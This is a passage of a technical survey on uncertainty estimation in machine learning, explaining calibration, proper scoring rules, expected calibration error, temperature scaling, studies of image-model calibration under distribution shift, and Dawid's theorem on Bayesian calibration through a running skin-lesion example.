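# Uncertainty Estimation in Machine Learning: Calibration, Bayesian Methods and Claims of Safety

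## What uncertainty estimation is and how the research is divided

Uncertainty estimation, often called uncertainty quantification (UQ), is the part of machine learning and statistics that estimates how reliable a model's prediction is. For example, a weather forecast may give a 70% chance of rain, a house-price model may return a range instead of a single figure, and a diagnostic system may pass a difficult scan to a radiologist.

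An uncertainty estimate applies to a single prediction. An accuracy of 90% on a test set describes a model's average performance over the whole set, so it is the same number for a sharp photograph and a blurred one. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of a patient, who cares more about how reliable a test result is for her than about how reliable the test is on average.

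*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) separates uncertainty about a quantity inside a theory or model, such as a cosmological parameter, from uncertainty about a future observation. Most of the machine-learning work concerns predictions of observations because these can be checked. The observation eventually arrives and either falls inside the predicted range or doesn't, whereas nobody can look up the true value of the parameter.

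### A thousand skin lesions

Suppose a clinic has photographs of 1,000 skin lesions, 100 of them malignant, and three models that each estimate the probability that a lesion is malignant. Models A and B sort the photographs into the same two groups. Model C gives every photograph the same probability.

| Photographs | Malignant | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 40 | 5% | 1% | 10% |
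| 200 | 60 | 30% | 60% | 10% |

Model A's probabilities match what happened (40 of 800 is 5%, and 60 of 200 is 30%), which statisticians call calibration. Model C is also calibrated, since 10% of all the lesions are malignant, but its predictions are no use for deciding which patient to see first. Model B separates the lesions exactly as well as Model A, but its probabilities are wrong.

### From a network's scores to a probability

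A model's predictive distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible outcomes for one input. When the model predicts whether a lesion is malignant or benign, the distribution is two numbers, p for malignant and 1 − p for benign. When it predicts a house price, the distribution is a curve over all possible prices.

A neural network that classifies images usually gets its predictive distribution from a function called softmax. The network's last layer produces one raw score per class, and softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. With two classes and raw scores a and b, the first class receives eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). The outputs are positive and add up to one, so they have the form of probabilities, but they may not behave like probabilities. Adding the same constant to a and b does not change the outputs, so raw scores of 8 and 8 give each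 class 0.5, and so do −8 and −8.

*A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) illustrates the consequence with a toy classifier for cats and dogs. The classifier may give a photograph of both animals 50% for each, which looks like doubt even if the network has detected clear features of both. It may give a photograph of a cactus 15% and 85%, because softmax has no output for "neither". Real networks fail in a similar way. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two test photographs that EfficientNet, an image classifier from 2019, misclassified as "typewriter keyboard" and "stone wall" with probabilities of 83% and 88%. However, Fakour and colleagues also describe work in which softmax did reasonably well at identifying unfamiliar inputs, provided that the network was deep and the data contained little noise.

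A confidence score is any number that should be higher when a prediction is more likely to be right. The largest softmax probability often serves as one, but a confidence score need not be a probability, so it can be negative or greater than 1.

Bayesian methods produce a predictive distribution differently, starting with a prior, the probabilities that the modeller gives to the possible values of a model's parameters before seeing any data. The likelihood is how probable each of those values makes the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the total is one gives the posterior, the probabilities of the parameter values after seeing the data. For example, a clinic might estimate what share of its lesions are malignant, using a mild prior that counts for as much as two malignant and two benign cases. After ten lesions, one of them malignant, the probability that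 the next is malignant is 3 in 14, or 21%. After 1,000 lesions, 100 of them malignant, it is 102 in 1,004, or 10.2%, and the prior has almost no effect. This probability, called the posterior predictive, is an average over all the parameter values, weighted by the posterior. The average is easy to calculate for the one parameter in this example, but a neural network can have billions, so researchers have to approximate it.

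### Representing uncertainty and summarising it

Wimmer (2025), in *Representing and Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, splits uncertainty estimation into two tasks that papers often run together. One is to represent the uncertainty, which means choosing an object with room for more than one possibility: a probability, a distribution over models, a set of outcomes, a bare score. The other is to summarise that object in a number, such as a variance, an entropy or the size of a set. (Wimmer keeps the word "quantification" for the summary alone, whereas most of the literature uses it for both tasks.)

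Her example is a die that may be loaded. The next throw can be represented by the set {1, 3, 5}, or by a distribution with 60% on 1, 20% on 3 and 20% on 5. The distribution carries more information because it shows that 1 is the most likely result, but it needs stronger assumptions. The natural summary of the set is its size, three. The distribution can be summarized in several ways, and the choice between them matters.

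Variance measures how far outcomes tend to lie from their average. Entropy, the sum of −p log p over the outcomes, ignores their numerical values and measures only how widely the probability is spread. A trick die that lands on 1 half the time and on 6 the other half has higher variance than a fair die (6.25 against 2.92) but lower entropy (1 bit against 2.58). Which throw is "more uncertain" therefore depends on what the measure is for. Variance makes sense for house prices because the distance between outcomes matters. Entropy is the usual choice for labels such as "cat", "dog" and "cactus", which have no distance between them to measure.

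The representation also limits what any summary can recover. Suppose ten separately trained networks all assign one lesion a probability of 30%, while for another lesion five assign 10% and five assign 50%. The average is 30% both times. If the software keeps only the average, no formula can recover the disagreement. If it keeps all ten numbers, their standard deviation is zero for the first lesion and 20 percentage points for the second. Methods that keep many models do so largely to retain this information.

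### Scoring an estimate

No one can observe the correct amount of uncertainty. A model may give a lesion a 30% chance of being malignant, but we learn only whether it was malignant or benign. Evaluating these forecasts therefore requires many cases and a rule that assigns each forecast a penalty based on the outcome.

Suppose a forecast gives a lesion probability p of being malignant, and the outcome y is 1 if the lesion is malignant and 0 if it is benign. The Brier score is (p − y)². The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the outcome, so it is −log p for a malignant lesion and −log(1 − p) for a benign one. Evaluators average each score over all cases, and a lower average is better.

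Both are proper scoring rules. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define the property through a forecaster who believes that the outcome follows some distribution Q but may report any distribution P. A rule S is proper if the expected penalty for honesty is never higher than for any other report:

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q)

A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters can get the best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. The Brier score, (p − y)², is strictly proper, where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance of malignancy is 30% and reports p expects a penalty of 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p², which equals (p − 0.3)² + 0.21 and is smallest at p = 0.3. The absolute error, |p − y|, is not proper. Its expected value is 0.3 + 0.4p, which is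 smallest at p = 0, so the same forecaster would score best by reporting that malignancy is impossible.

The three skin models score as follows, with natural logarithms.

| | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.080 | 0.281 |
| Model C | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| Model B | 0.099 | 0.351 |

Model B ranks last under both scoring rules, behind a model that does not distinguish between lesions. Model B does separate the groups, but this does not offset the penalty for assigning a 60% probability of malignancy to lesions of which only 30% are malignant. The two rules agree here, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

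Scoring conventions differ between papers, which can confuse readers who compare them. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines scoring rules so that higher is better. The original Brier score, from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), sums the squared differences for every class, including both rain and no rain, so it ranges from 0 to 2 and would give Model A 0.160. Brier's example used ten rain forecasts, with rain on three occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, while a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42.

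Some uses need only the order of the confidence scores, and the usual measure for them is the AUROC for errors (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than a random ordering. In the lesion example, each photograph gets its more probable label, and that label's probability is the confidence score. Model C labels everything benign with the same confidence and gets 0.5. Model A also labels everything benign, is wrong 100 times, and gets 0.72. Model B labels the group of 200 as malignant, is wrong 180 times, and gets 0.85. Model B has the worst Brier score of the three but the highest AUROC, partly because it makes many more errors at low confidence. AUROC measures only how well a model's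 confidence separates its own errors from its own correct predictions, so it is a poor way to choose between models that make different errors.

All these figures describe one batch of photographs. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, caused, for example, by a new camera or a different mix of patients. If Model A is used at a specialist clinic where 45% of the lesions it rates at 30% are malignant, its 30% estimate is too low there, even though the model hasn't changed. In a more extreme example from Wimmer, an animal classifier confidently labels a golf ball "cow" because both appear on grass. Ideally, the uncertainty estimate would rise on such inputs, but whether it does depends on the method. Haußmann and colleagues note that most procedures are calibrated only when the test data come from the same source as the training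 data.

### The research communities

Researchers have split these problems among several communities, each with its own outputs and its own habits of evaluation.

| Community | What it outputs | Usual metric | Question the metric answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian deep learning | A predictive distribution, averaged over many versions of a network | Log score on new data | How much probability did the model give to what happened? |
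| Calibration | Corrected probabilities | Expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency | Of the cases given 30%, do about 30% occur? |
| Conformal prediction | A set or interval of outcomes | Coverage, together with average set size | How often does the set contain the true outcome, and how large is it? |
| Selective prediction | An answer, or no answer | Error rate at each answered share | If the model answers only its most confident cases, how many answers are wrong? |
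| Misclassification detection | A confidence score for each prediction | AUROC for errors | Do right predictions score higher than wrong ones? |
| Out-of-distribution detection | A score for how unfamiliar an input is | AUROC for familiar against unfamiliar inputs | Do inputs unlike the training data stand out? |
| Language-model uncertainty | A confidence score or a statement of confidence for a written answer | AUROC for errors, or calibration error, over graded answers | Are the more confident answers more often correct? |

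These areas of research overlap. A Bayesian network can supply the score for out-of-distribution detection, and a conformal method can start from softmax outputs. Terms are also used inconsistently. In conformal prediction, "coverage" is how often the set contains the truth, while in selective prediction it is the share of cases that the model answers, for which "answered share" is a safer name. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) complain in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* that papers often neither define uncertainty consistently nor explain its causes clearly. When a method is said to "improve uncertainty estimation", readers should first check which metric was used, since the lesion models show that a gain on one row of the table can be a loss on another.

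The communities have different origins. Brier worked for the US Weather Bureau and wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by "hedging"; he cites discussions of numerical confidence in forecasts that go back to 1906. A separate literature, dating from 1970, covers the option of refusing to classify a hard case. In the 1990s David MacKay and Radford Neal developed Bayesian neural networks, and in 1994 Nix and Weigend trained networks to output a variance along with a mean. Research grew rapidly after about 2015, once deep networks were accurate enough that people wanted to rely on them. In 2015 Goodfellow and colleagues showed that a change invisible to the eye could make a classifier label a photograph of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Wimmer, however, attributes most of the impetus to the overconfidence of ordinary softmax classifiers, which Guo and colleagues made famous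 in 2017 by comparing the networks' predicted probabilities with how often they were right.

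## What calibration measures and what it leaves out

Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, has a formal definition. For a model f that estimates the chance that a lesion is malignant, the condition is

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p

for every probability p that the model gives. X is a photograph drawn at random, f(X) is the model's probability for it, and Y is the outcome (1 for malignant, 0 for benign). The left-hand side is therefore the share of malignant lesions among the photographs that received the same p.

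The condition does not limit how varied the photographs in such a group can be, so Model C can meet it with a single group of 1,000. Calibration also measures only the results, not the reasoning that produced the numbers, although Dawid proved in 1982 that a coherent Bayesian forecaster must expect to be calibrated.

### More than two classes

When a model chooses between many classes, as image classifiers usually do, researchers use "calibrated" in three senses. In the definitions, f(X) is the model's whole list of probabilities and fₖ(X) is its probability for class k.

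- Full calibration requires P(Y = k | f(X) = p) = pₖ for every list p and every class k. Among images that received the same list, each class has to occur as often as the list states.
- Class-wise calibration requires P(Y = k | fₖ(X) = p) = p for every class k. It takes one class at a time and ignores the rest of the list.
- Top-label calibration looks only at the most probable class. Of the images whose top class received 80%, that class has to be right for 80%.

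*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a diagnosis system that assigns a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, 10% of an aggressive cancer and 40% of some other condition. Suppose 100 patients receive this prediction, and 50 have a benign tumour, 30 an aggressive cancer and 20 something else. The system is top-label calibrated for these patients because its first choice, given a 50% chance, was right half the time. But it understated the risk of aggressive cancer by a factor of three. Class-wise calibration, which checks the probabilities for each class separately, would catch this error. It can still miss errors when two groups of patients receive the same probability of aggressive cancer but different probabilities of the other conditions, because an overestimate for one group can cancel an underestimate for the other.

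Most published figures for image models concern top-label calibration. Full calibration is hard to test because a model rarely gives two images the same list of probabilities. ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs, has 1,000 classes, so even if the probabilities are rounded coarsely, there are far more possible lists than images. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) therefore tests calibration on ImageNet with a kernel measure, which pools images with similar lists instead of sorting them into bins. A language model's written answer has no fixed list of classes, so it needs a different test.

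### Reliability diagrams and the expected calibration error

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against predicted probability, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Model A has points at (5%, 5%) and (30%, 30%), and Model C has one point at (10%, 10%). Model B has a point at (1%, 5%), above the diagonal because the predicted risk is too low, and another at (60%, 30%), below the diagonal because the predicted risk is too high. When the diagram plots accuracy against top-label confidence, points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and those above it indicate underconfidence.

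Real models output many different probabilities, so researchers sort predictions into bins, such as 0 to 10%, and plot one point per bin. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds. The expected calibration error (ECE), which Naeini and colleagues introduced in 2015, weights each bin's gap by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |observed frequency in bin m − average stated probability in bin m|

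where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. For Model B, with one bin for each of its two probabilities, this gives

0.8 × |0.05 − 0.01| + 0.2 × |0.30 − 0.60| = 0.032 + 0.060 = 0.092.

Models A and C both have an ECE of zero. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.30 for Model B. The harm from such a gap depends on the decision the probability is used to make.

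By ECE, Model C is better than Model B. But a clinic that used Model B to decide whom to see first would call in the same 200 patients as one that used Model A. If AUROC measures how well a model separates malignant from benign lesions, rather than its own right labels from its wrong ones, it is 0.72 for Models A and B and 0.5 for Model C. Someone with the biopsy results could also easily turn Model B into Model A by replacing every 1% with 5% and every 60% with 30%, but replacing Model C's probabilities in this way wouldn't improve it.

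### Splitting the Brier score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula in 1973 that separates these two kinds of failure. Take a group of cases that all received probability p, and let o be the frequency with which the event happened in the group. The group's average Brier score is

(p − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first part is the group's calibration error, squared. The second is the variation left among cases that the model treats alike. Averaging over the groups, weighted by size, and writing ō for the overall frequency of the event gives

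Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

where reliability is the average of (p − o)², resolution is the average of (o − ō)², and uncertainty is ō(1 − ō). The name "reliability" is confusing because a lower value is better. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is, so it is the same for every model on the same data, here 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
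|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.080 |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Model B | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.099 |

Models A and B have the same resolution because they sort the lesions into the same groups. Model B scores worse than Model C only because its reliability term (0.8 × 0.04² + 0.2 × 0.30² = 0.019) is larger than the 0.010 it gains from resolution. Because the reliability term squares each calibration error, the 200 lesions at 60% account for 93% of it, compared with about two-thirds of Model B's ECE.

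The three terms add up exactly to the Brier score only when all the predictions in each bin have the same probability.

### Why calibration error is hard to estimate

Each lesion model outputs only one or two different probabilities, so we can check its calibration by counting the outcomes in each group. A neural network may give every image a slightly different probability, in which case each group holds a single image. Putting similar probabilities into bins solves this problem but creates others.

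Errors inside a bin can cancel. Suppose a model gives half its cases 21% and the other half 29%, and the true frequencies are the other way round. Every stated probability is off by 8 percentage points, but a bin from 20% to 30% has an average stated probability of 25% and an observed frequency of 25%, so the binned ECE is zero. Kumar and colleagues proved that binning can only lower the measured error, never raise it, given unlimited data. They also tested how much this matters in practice. They took an ImageNet network with 64.3% accuracy, recalibrated it with 20,000 images and measured the result on 25,000 others. With 15 bins, the usual number at the time, the calibration error looked like about 0.02, but finer bins showed it to be at least twice that. (Their main measure squares the gaps and takes a root at the end, but they report the same pattern for ECE.)

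Finer bins hold fewer predictions, so chance inflates the ECE estimate more. For a perfectly calibrated model, the observed frequency in a bin of 25 predictions at 70% will differ from 70% by about 7 percentage points on average. With 2,500 predictions, the average difference is about 0.7 points. Because ECE takes absolute values, these gaps add up instead of cancelling. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) showed in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the size of this bias also depends on the model's accuracy. In one family of image networks, whether the more accurate models had lower or higher ECE depended on the number of bins.

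ECE can also jump when a model's predictions barely change, and more data would not fix this. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two equally common inputs, one whose label is always 0 and one whose label is always 1. A model that gives both inputs 50% is calibrated and has an ECE of zero. If it instead gives the first 49% and the second 51%, it has barely changed and has, if anything, improved, but its ECE jumps to 0.49 because each prediction is now compared separately with an observed frequency of 0% or 100%. With equal-width bins, the measured ECE of the changed model is near zero if the number of bins is odd and near one half if it is even, because an even number puts a boundary at 50%.

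#### Alternatives to binned ECE

Kumar and colleagues recommend an estimator from meteorology that corrects for the error that chance alone would produce. For a given precision with B bins, the number of cases it requires is proportional to √B, rather than to B as with the usual estimator. To make a model's error measurable, they also propose fitting a smooth correction to its output, then replacing each corrected probability with the average for its bin. The model then has only B possible outputs, and anyone can check each against the observed frequency.

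Błasiok and colleagues start instead from a definition of what a calibration measure ought to approximate. The distance from calibration is the average amount by which someone would have to change a model's probabilities to reach the nearest perfectly calibrated model:

distance(f) = the smallest average of |f(X) − g(X)| over all calibrated models g

The model that outputs 49% and 51% has a distance of 0.01, because a model that always outputs 50% is calibrated. This matches intuition much better than 0.49. But the distance can't be calculated from a list of predictions and labels, which is all that most evaluations keep. The nearest calibrated model may treat two inputs differently even though f gives them the same probability, and the list doesn't show which inputs those are.

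Even the best measure based on such a list can determine the distance only to within a square. Ignoring constant factors, a model at a true distance of 0.01 could have a measured value anywhere from 0.01 to 0.1. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) cites a newer result that, for a related measure, telling a value of about ε from one of about ε² can take a number of samples that grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs, which is enormous for photographs.

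For use in practice, Błasiok and colleagues suggest a kernel measure or a modified form of binned ECE. The modified form shifts all the bin boundaries by a random amount, computes the ECE, and adds the average bin width. The added width accounts for errors that binning may miss, so the total is an upper bound on the distance from calibration. The Brier and log scores don't use bins, but they combine calibration with resolution, so a better score doesn't show which of the two improved.

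### Calibrated overall and wrong for every subgroup

A calibrated model can still give every patient the wrong probability. Suppose half of the patients in each of Model A's two groups are under 50, and the malignant lesions are distributed by age as follows.

| Model A's estimate | Under 50 | 50 and over | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 of 400 (1%) | 36 of 400 (9%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| 30% | 10 of 100 (10%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |

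The last column matches the estimates exactly, so the ECE is still zero. But Model A's risk estimates are too high for every younger patient and too low for every older one. An older patient with an estimate of 30% belongs to a group in which half the lesions are malignant.

Statisticians call this error grouping loss, and Perez-Lebel and colleagues have worked on estimating it for neural networks. It is the average squared difference between each case's true probability and the frequency among all cases given the same prediction. For the age split it comes to 0.8 × 0.04² + 0.2 × 0.20² = 0.009, so a model that used age correctly could lower the Brier score from 0.080 to 0.071. The full grouping loss is probably larger, because the photographs may contain other useful differences that neither the model nor the table accounts for. In Murphy's terms, a model with high grouping loss has less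 resolution than the data allow.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a stricter standard in 2018, called multicalibration, which requires a model to be approximately calibrated within every subgroup in a chosen collection. The subgroups may overlap. Their algorithm searches for a subgroup and a level of prediction where the stated probability and the observed frequency differ by more than some tolerance, corrects those predictions, and searches again. In the example, it might first find the 100 older patients whose stated probability is 30% and raise it to 50%, which lowers the Brier score by 0.1 × 0.20² = 0.004. Every correction lowers the score by at least a fixed amount, and the score can't fall below zero, so the search must end.

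Multicalibration does not guarantee calibration for subgroups outside the collection. Adding more subgroups helps, but each needs enough labelled cases to estimate its outcome frequencies reliably, and the sampling problems of ECE recur in every subgroup. If the collection included every individual, multicalibration would require knowing each patient's true probability, which no finite data set can supply.

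### Temperature scaling

The most popular repair for a miscalibrated neural network is temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) introduced for this purpose in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. It works in four steps:

1. Train the network as usual, then leave its weights alone.
2. Run it on labelled images that it did not train on, and store its raw scores.
3. Find the single positive number T for which softmax(scores / T) gets the best average log score on these images.
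4. Divide the raw scores of every new image by this T before applying softmax.

For example, raw scores of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. Dividing the scores by T = 2 gives 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become about 67%, 24% and 9%. The network becomes less confident when T is above 1 and more confident when T is below 1. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Guo and colleagues report that finding T takes a fraction of a second.

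T is a single number, so it can correct only general overconfidence or underconfidence. With two classes, dividing the scores by T can move probabilities towards or away from 50% but never across it, so it cannot fully correct Model B, which gives 60% to lesions that should get 30%. The best T for Model B is about 1.6, which changes its two outputs to 5.6% and 56% and lowers its ECE only from 0.092 to 0.057. An older method, Platt scaling, multiplies the score by one number and adds another. With the log-odds of malignancy as the score, multiplying by 0.42 and subtracting 1.02 turns Model B into Model A. Histogram binning is more flexible than either method because it replaces the output in each bin with the observed frequency there.

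More flexible methods need more data, however. Guo and colleagues also tried matrix scaling, which fits a weight for every pair of classes. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it raised one network's ECE from 16.5% to 25.5% because it overfitted the validation images. None of these methods can reduce the errors in the age table, because they use only the network's scores and so give two patients with the same scores the same probability.

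### Image models on familiar data

Research from 2005 found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues showed that this was no longer true of the networks of 2017. They tested convolutional networks on six image data sets and other networks on several collections of text. Before any correction, the ECE, calculated with 15 bins, was typically between 4% and 10%. The table gives a few of their results.

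| Data | Network | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, a small design from 1998 | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet with 110 layers | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| ImageNet | ResNet with 152 layers | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | Deep averaging network | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| Reuters (text) | Deep averaging network | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Guo and colleagues explain the miscalibration by the training loss, which for these networks is the log score. Once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the log score on the same images got worse. Deeper and wider networks had higher ECE, as did networks trained with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights), though Guo and colleagues say they can't claim these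 factors caused the miscalibration. The figures after scaling are probably too low, given what Kumar and colleagues later found about 15 bins.

Four years after this work, Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image models from 16 families to see whether more accurate networks are worse calibrated, as many people had concluded from it. The newest families, including the Vision Transformer (ViT), were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017, and they were still better calibrated after temperature scaling. Within most families, though, the larger models had slightly higher ECE. The amount of pretraining data seemed to make little difference. A ResNet-based model had an ECE of about 1.8% after scaling whether it had trained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture mattered most, since two of the best-calibrated families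 used no convolutions (filters that slide across the image).

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, with three older ones on ImageNet. The newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated, and they were underconfident rather than overconfident, meaning that they were right more often than their confidence implied. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, against 81.8% and 3.8% for ViT. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for ViT. Architecture is an unlikely explanation for the underconfidence, because ConvNeXt is convolutional while BEiT and EVA are transformers. All three had extensive pretraining and strong regularisation, but Hekler and colleagues did not run the experiments that would separate these causes. The models the paper calls "current-generation" also date from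 around 2022, so the results may not hold for the image models of 2026.

The ranking changed again on medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four of the networks on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, retinal scans and skin lesion photographs, and the convolutional networks were better calibrated than the transformers on all four data sets. For models that label images without any training on the task, *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average ECE of 4.4% and accuracy of about 74% over ten specialised benchmarks. There seems to be no general answer to whether modern image models are calibrated, or even whether they tend to be overconfident.

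### Image models under distribution shift

Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested six methods on artificial two-class data for which they knew the exact probability at every point, so they didn't need to group predictions into bins. All six were well calibrated on data similar to the training data, but none of the four deep-learning methods consistently became more uncertain on points far from the training data.

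Researchers usually study distribution shift in image models with altered or newly collected versions of ImageNet. Minderer and colleagues found that calibration generally got worse as they blurred or otherwise corrupted the images, but more slowly for larger models and the newest model families. The models with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on ordinary ImageNet were also the best on several shifted sets, which suggested that calibration on familiar data was a reasonable guide to calibration on unfamiliar data.

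Hekler and colleagues found that as corruption increased, the newer models became less accurate but their ECE fell. On ImageNet-V2, a fresh set of test photographs, it fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points, while the older models' ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points. Shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, and the newer models started out underconfident, so the two errors partly cancelled. The fall in ECE is therefore not evidence that these models could identify difficult images.

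The same mechanism can make temperature scaling harmful. An underconfident network gets a T below 1, which raises its confidence on every image, including corrupted ones that it often gets wrong. For EVA, scaling with a T fitted on clean images raised the ECE by 1.8 points at the second-highest level of corruption and by 3.4 points at the highest. On the skin photographs, ECE and the error rate rose together for all the networks, as in the older pattern.

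The largest recent study, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), uses real shifts instead of artificial corruption. The researchers trained 420 models on eight tasks, with changes such as a new hospital scanner, a different staining method for tissue samples or wildlife cameras in new places. Models that started from a large pretrained network were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, both on familiar data and under shift. After a further test, the researchers attributed the advantage under shift to the pretraining and not to the size of the network. This does not quite contradict Minderer and colleagues, who varied the amount of pretraining and measured its effect on ImageNet itself.

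Roschewitz and colleagues also found a simple way to improve the calibration of single models under shift. When fitting T, they added photographs of textures unrelated to the task, about a tenth as many as the ordinary validation images. Calibration under shift improved on all eight tasks, and plain temperature scaling with this addition did at least as well as a method designed specifically for shift. On several tasks, though, calibration on familiar data got worse. The unrelated images probably push the model towards lower confidence, which improves calibration when accuracy has dropped but worsens it otherwise. Whether the method is worth using therefore depends on how much the data will change.

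Results on satellite images give less reason to trust a test on familiar data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares pretrained models for such images. Their calibration ranking on clean data was a poor guide to their ranking under shift or when labelled data was scarce. With 1% of the data, the rank correlation was only 0.28, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Models pretrained on satellite images hardly differed from general-purpose ones on clean data, but they had higher ECE at every severity of every corruption tested and erred towards overconfidence. Minderer and colleagues' rankings may have been more stable because they compared whole families of models that differed widely in quality.

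## Whether Bayesian reasoning produces calibrated probabilities

A forecaster is coherent, in the Bayesian sense, if their probabilities obey the laws of probability. Someone who breaks these laws can be led to accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that any coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. But a forecaster can be certain of this and still be miscalibrated.

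### Dawid's theorem

Suppose a forecaster has a single probability distribution, Π, over everything they might ever observe. Each evening they work out the chance of rain tomorrow by conditioning Π on what they have seen so far. A critic then picks out some days for a test, using any rule that relies only on information available before the outcome. The rule might be "days with a forecast between 29% and 31%" or "days that follow a wet day". If the number of test days grows without limit, then with probability one according to Π,

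(share of test days with rain) − (average forecast on test days) → 0.

The first rule gives ordinary calibration at 30%. The proof has four steps:

1. Take the error on each test day, which is 1 minus the forecast if it rains and 0 minus the forecast if it doesn't. By the forecaster's own probabilities, its expected value is zero whatever happened before.
2. Divide the error on the nth test day by n and add up the results. The running total is a martingale, which means that it behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game.
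3. The variance of this total can never exceed ¼ × (1 + ¼ + 1/9 + …), or about 0.41. A martingale with bounded variance settles down to a limit.
4. By a standard result called Kronecker's lemma, the plain average of the errors must then go to zero.

The critic can't choose days with hindsight, since a rule that picked only dry days would make any forecaster look bad. The forecaster also needs feedback. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the forecaster thinks the two equally likely. If they have to forecast every toss before seeing any, they must say 50% each time, even though they know the frequency of heads will be close to 90% or 10%. If they see the result of each toss before forecasting the next, their forecasts soon move close to the coin's true rate.

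The theorem has the odd consequence that a coherent forecaster must attribute a bad record to bad luck, however long the record gets. Dawid imagines a forecaster who states a median for each day's maximum temperature and then finds that the maximum exceeded the median on 80% of days. By the forecaster's own probabilities, each day's maximum had an even chance of doing so, independently of the others. Adjusting the forecasts in response, as temperature scaling does for a neural network, would be incoherent.

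### A prior that excludes the true rate

Coherence only requires that beliefs be consistent with each other. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane gives the example of someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent and certain of being calibrated, but at least one of their forecasts will probably be wrong within a week.

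Dawid gives conditions under which the forecasts will be calibrated. The model must include the true distribution, the prior must cover every distribution in the model, and the data must make it possible to distinguish between them. Under some mild technical conditions, the posterior then converges on the true distribution. A model that does not include the true distribution is called misspecified.

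For example, suppose a clinic is sure that between 20% and 40% of its lesions are malignant, and spreads its prior evenly over that range, but the true rate is 60%. After 100 lesions, 60 of them malignant, the clinic gives the next one a probability of about 39%. After 1,000 lesions, 600 of them malignant, it gives 39.9%, and 95% of the posterior lies between 39.6% and 40%. However much data it collects, the clinic will never give a probability above 40%, even though 60% of lesions are malignant, because a rate with no weight in the prior gets none in the posterior. The posterior settles near 40% because that rate has the lowest average log loss of those the prior allows (0.754, compared with 0.673 for the true rate).

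The clinic also becomes more confident as it collects data, because the posterior narrows around the wrong value. It could still discover the problem by checking whether its model fits the data. If the rate were 40% or less, the chance of 600 or more malignant lesions in 1,000 would be below 1 in 10³⁵.

Misspecification can be harder to see than this. Suppose it rains on 80% of days after a wet day and on 20% of days after a dry one, but the forecaster's model treats days as independent, with one fixed chance of rain. The forecasts will settle near 50%, the overall frequency, and a reliability diagram will look perfect. The error appears only when someone checks the days after wet days separately, which is why Dawid proved the theorem for so many ways of choosing test days.

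### No prior is calibrated on every sequence

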